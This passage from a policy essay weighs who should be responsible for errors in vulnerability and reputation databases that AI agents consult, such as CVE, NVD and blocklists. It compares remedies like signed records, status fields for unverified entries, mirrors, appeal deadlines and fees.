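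In *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI*, Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek of the Institute for Security and Technology responded to NIST with four structural changes for rebuilding the whole CVE system, not only the NVD. In their 2025 paper, they had already questioned why government analysts fill in details that a product's makers know better. They also proposed that the catalog reject records whose fields don't follow a fixed format, which would have caught the IBM record with nine version numbers in one field. But a strict format could delay an urgent record whose author doesn't yet know every affected version. The catalog could accept such a record if the field is clearly marked "unknown".

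In January 2026, NIST had separately asked how to secure AI agents (NIST, 2026). *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026) counts more than 80 substantive comments on the request and describes it as focused on risks such as attacks on running models. Because NIST asked about agents and the database separately, both inquiries may leave open how an agent should treat an unreviewed record.

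### The case against duties for maintainers

The companies that build and deploy agents decide whether a harness makes a lookup, how it handles errors, and whether the agent may act alone. They also earn money from agents, while many maintainers publish their lists for free. It therefore seems fairer to make these companies responsible than the maintainers. Zabierek and Lord (2026) argue in *Introducing the Software Safety Institute* that software makers in general should be responsible for their software because they are best placed to prevent harm. This argument also applies to harnesses, which are software.

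Sanctions law already works roughly this way, since it holds the firm that makes a payment responsible, not the maintainer of the list. Firms respond by buying better software and keeping records. But strict liability also encourages firms to turn away innocent people who are falsely matched to the list, like the car buyer Sergio Ramirez.

Builders also can't fix problems they don't know about. The SQLite records had no field showing that nobody had tested the flaws. Each company could investigate every record itself, but that would repeat work the maintainer could do once.

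Formal duties could also drive volunteers away. Suppose two volunteers each spend five hours a week on a small blocklist, and a new law requires a reasoned reply to every appeal. If each reply takes half an hour, 20 appeals a week would take all their time. A spammer could easily send that many. The volunteers might reasonably close the list, as ORDB's volunteers did when they became too busy.

The CVE programme has a similar weakness because most of its more than 530 numbering authorities take part voluntarily. Leiserson and colleagues consider the two main risks of reform to be fragmentation and a fall in participation or in the quality of records. If an authority left to avoid the board's new penalties, MITRE would probably have to handle more reports about software it knows less well. The EU partly addressed this problem in the Cyber Resilience Act, which gives organisations that support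 open-source projects lighter duties and exempts them from fines.

Detailed rules can also become outdated. Lindsey Cerkovnik, who helped oversee CVE at CISA, supported putting the programme into law but told Government Executive that an overly specific law could make it hard to adapt (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years*). Her example was a pilot that lets selected AI companies assign identifiers to flaws their own models find, which may require people with AI expertise in the programme's leadership. This flexibility also carries a risk, because a company that sells agents could then write the records those agents rely on.

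Public control also risks political entries. A government that ran a reputation feed could list a newspaper that criticized it as dangerous, and agents would stop reading the paper without most users noticing. OFAC's listing of judges at the International Criminal Court shows that a government may use a list against people its allies support. Vulnerability records are harder to misuse this way, because anyone with the software can test a claim about it. But a government could delay a record while its spies use the flaw. Since 2021 China has required companies to report flaws in their products to a ministry within two days, which has led to fears that it will do this.

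Private control has its own dangers, as CISA argues, and the US seems to have largely avoided interfering with CVE's content. A law could also regulate procedure without letting officials choose entries, for example by requiring maintainers to publish each entry's date, source and review status. Large companies and government agencies could do this with little extra work, and volunteers could be exempt.

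### What each measure would fix

Several measures would help agents under any of the plans for CVE, and most already exist somewhere.

| Measure | Main failure it addresses | Cost to the maintainer | Existing example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed records | A fake server or an altered copy | Low after set-up | OFAC publishes hashes, a weaker form |
| Public change log | Errors that nobody can trace | Low | GitHub Advisory Database |
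| Status field for unverified entries | False entries that look confirmed | Low to add, higher to keep accurate | GitHub's "unreviewed" label |
| Published delay targets | Slow listing | Low to measure, high to meet | NIST's one-day target for exploited flaws |
| Mirrors | Outages | Moderate | CVE records on GitHub |
| Appeals with deadlines | False entries that remain | High, because people must review them | The UN Ombudsperson's 60-day rule |
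| Fees for heavy automated users | Lack of money | Moderate, for billing and support | Google's Web Risk |

A digital signature proves that an entry came from the maintainer and that nobody has changed it since. A published hash gives weaker protection, because an attacker who takes over the maintainer's website could replace both the list and the hash. The attacker would also need the maintainer's secret key to forge a signature. Signatures would have exposed the fake Spamhaus server of 2013, but they would not have helped against the SQLite batch, because MITRE would have signed those records itself.

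A change log lets users find out who added an entry, when it changed and which copies still contain an old error. The GitHub Advisory Database and OpenSSF's list of malicious packages both have public change histories. A public log is less suitable for phishing lists, because scammers could use it to learn how quickly the maintainer finds their sites and when to switch to new ones.

A status field could have the values "unverified", "confirmed by the vendor" and "reproduced by an independent tester". The harness could then warn the user about an unverified flaw but let the agent repair a reproduced one. Existing labels, such as NIST's "Not Scheduled" and CVE's "disputed", don't show whether anyone has tested the flaw. The field would become less useful if nearly every entry were unverified, because a harness that delayed repairs of unverified flaws would delay nearly every repair.

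A target for the median delay in listing threats would hide the slow cases. If a maintainer takes one day to list each of 90 threats and 300 days to list each of ten others, its median delay is one day but its average is about 31. *NIST Wants to Modernize the NVD* therefore asks NIST, which already prioritizes exploited flaws, to report how long it takes to enrich less prominent ones. Malware reports would also need a much shorter target than vulnerability records.

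Mirrors keep lookups working during an outage, but they can serve outdated entries. Signed expiry dates reduce this problem. The Update Framework, a design for secure software updates, uses them so that a program can detect a copy that has stopped receiving new data. If each copy of a list expired after six hours, a safeguard could reject yesterday's copy. But the maintainer would have to keep signing new copies during a long outage, or the copies on every mirror would expire.

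An appeal deadline needs a rule for when the maintainer misses it. If the entry is removed automatically, criminals will appeal against correct entries in the hope that reviewers won't respond in time. If it stays, the deadline does little for the person or company wrongly listed. A compromise for software and websites is to keep the entry but mark it as disputed once the deadline passes. People on sanctions lists need stronger protection because sanctions freeze their property, as the EU's highest court recognised in the case of Yassin Kadi.

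Fees could pay for much of this work. If heavy commercial users made a billion lookups a year, a charge of 0.38 cents each would replace the yearly contribution that the NVD lost from CISA. CISA has promised that CVE data will stay free, so maintainers can't charge for the records, which users can also download in bulk. A maintainer could instead sell extra services, such as guaranteed uptime or higher query limits. A flat yearly fee would be better than a charge per lookup, because charging per lookup would give companies a reason to make their agents check less often.
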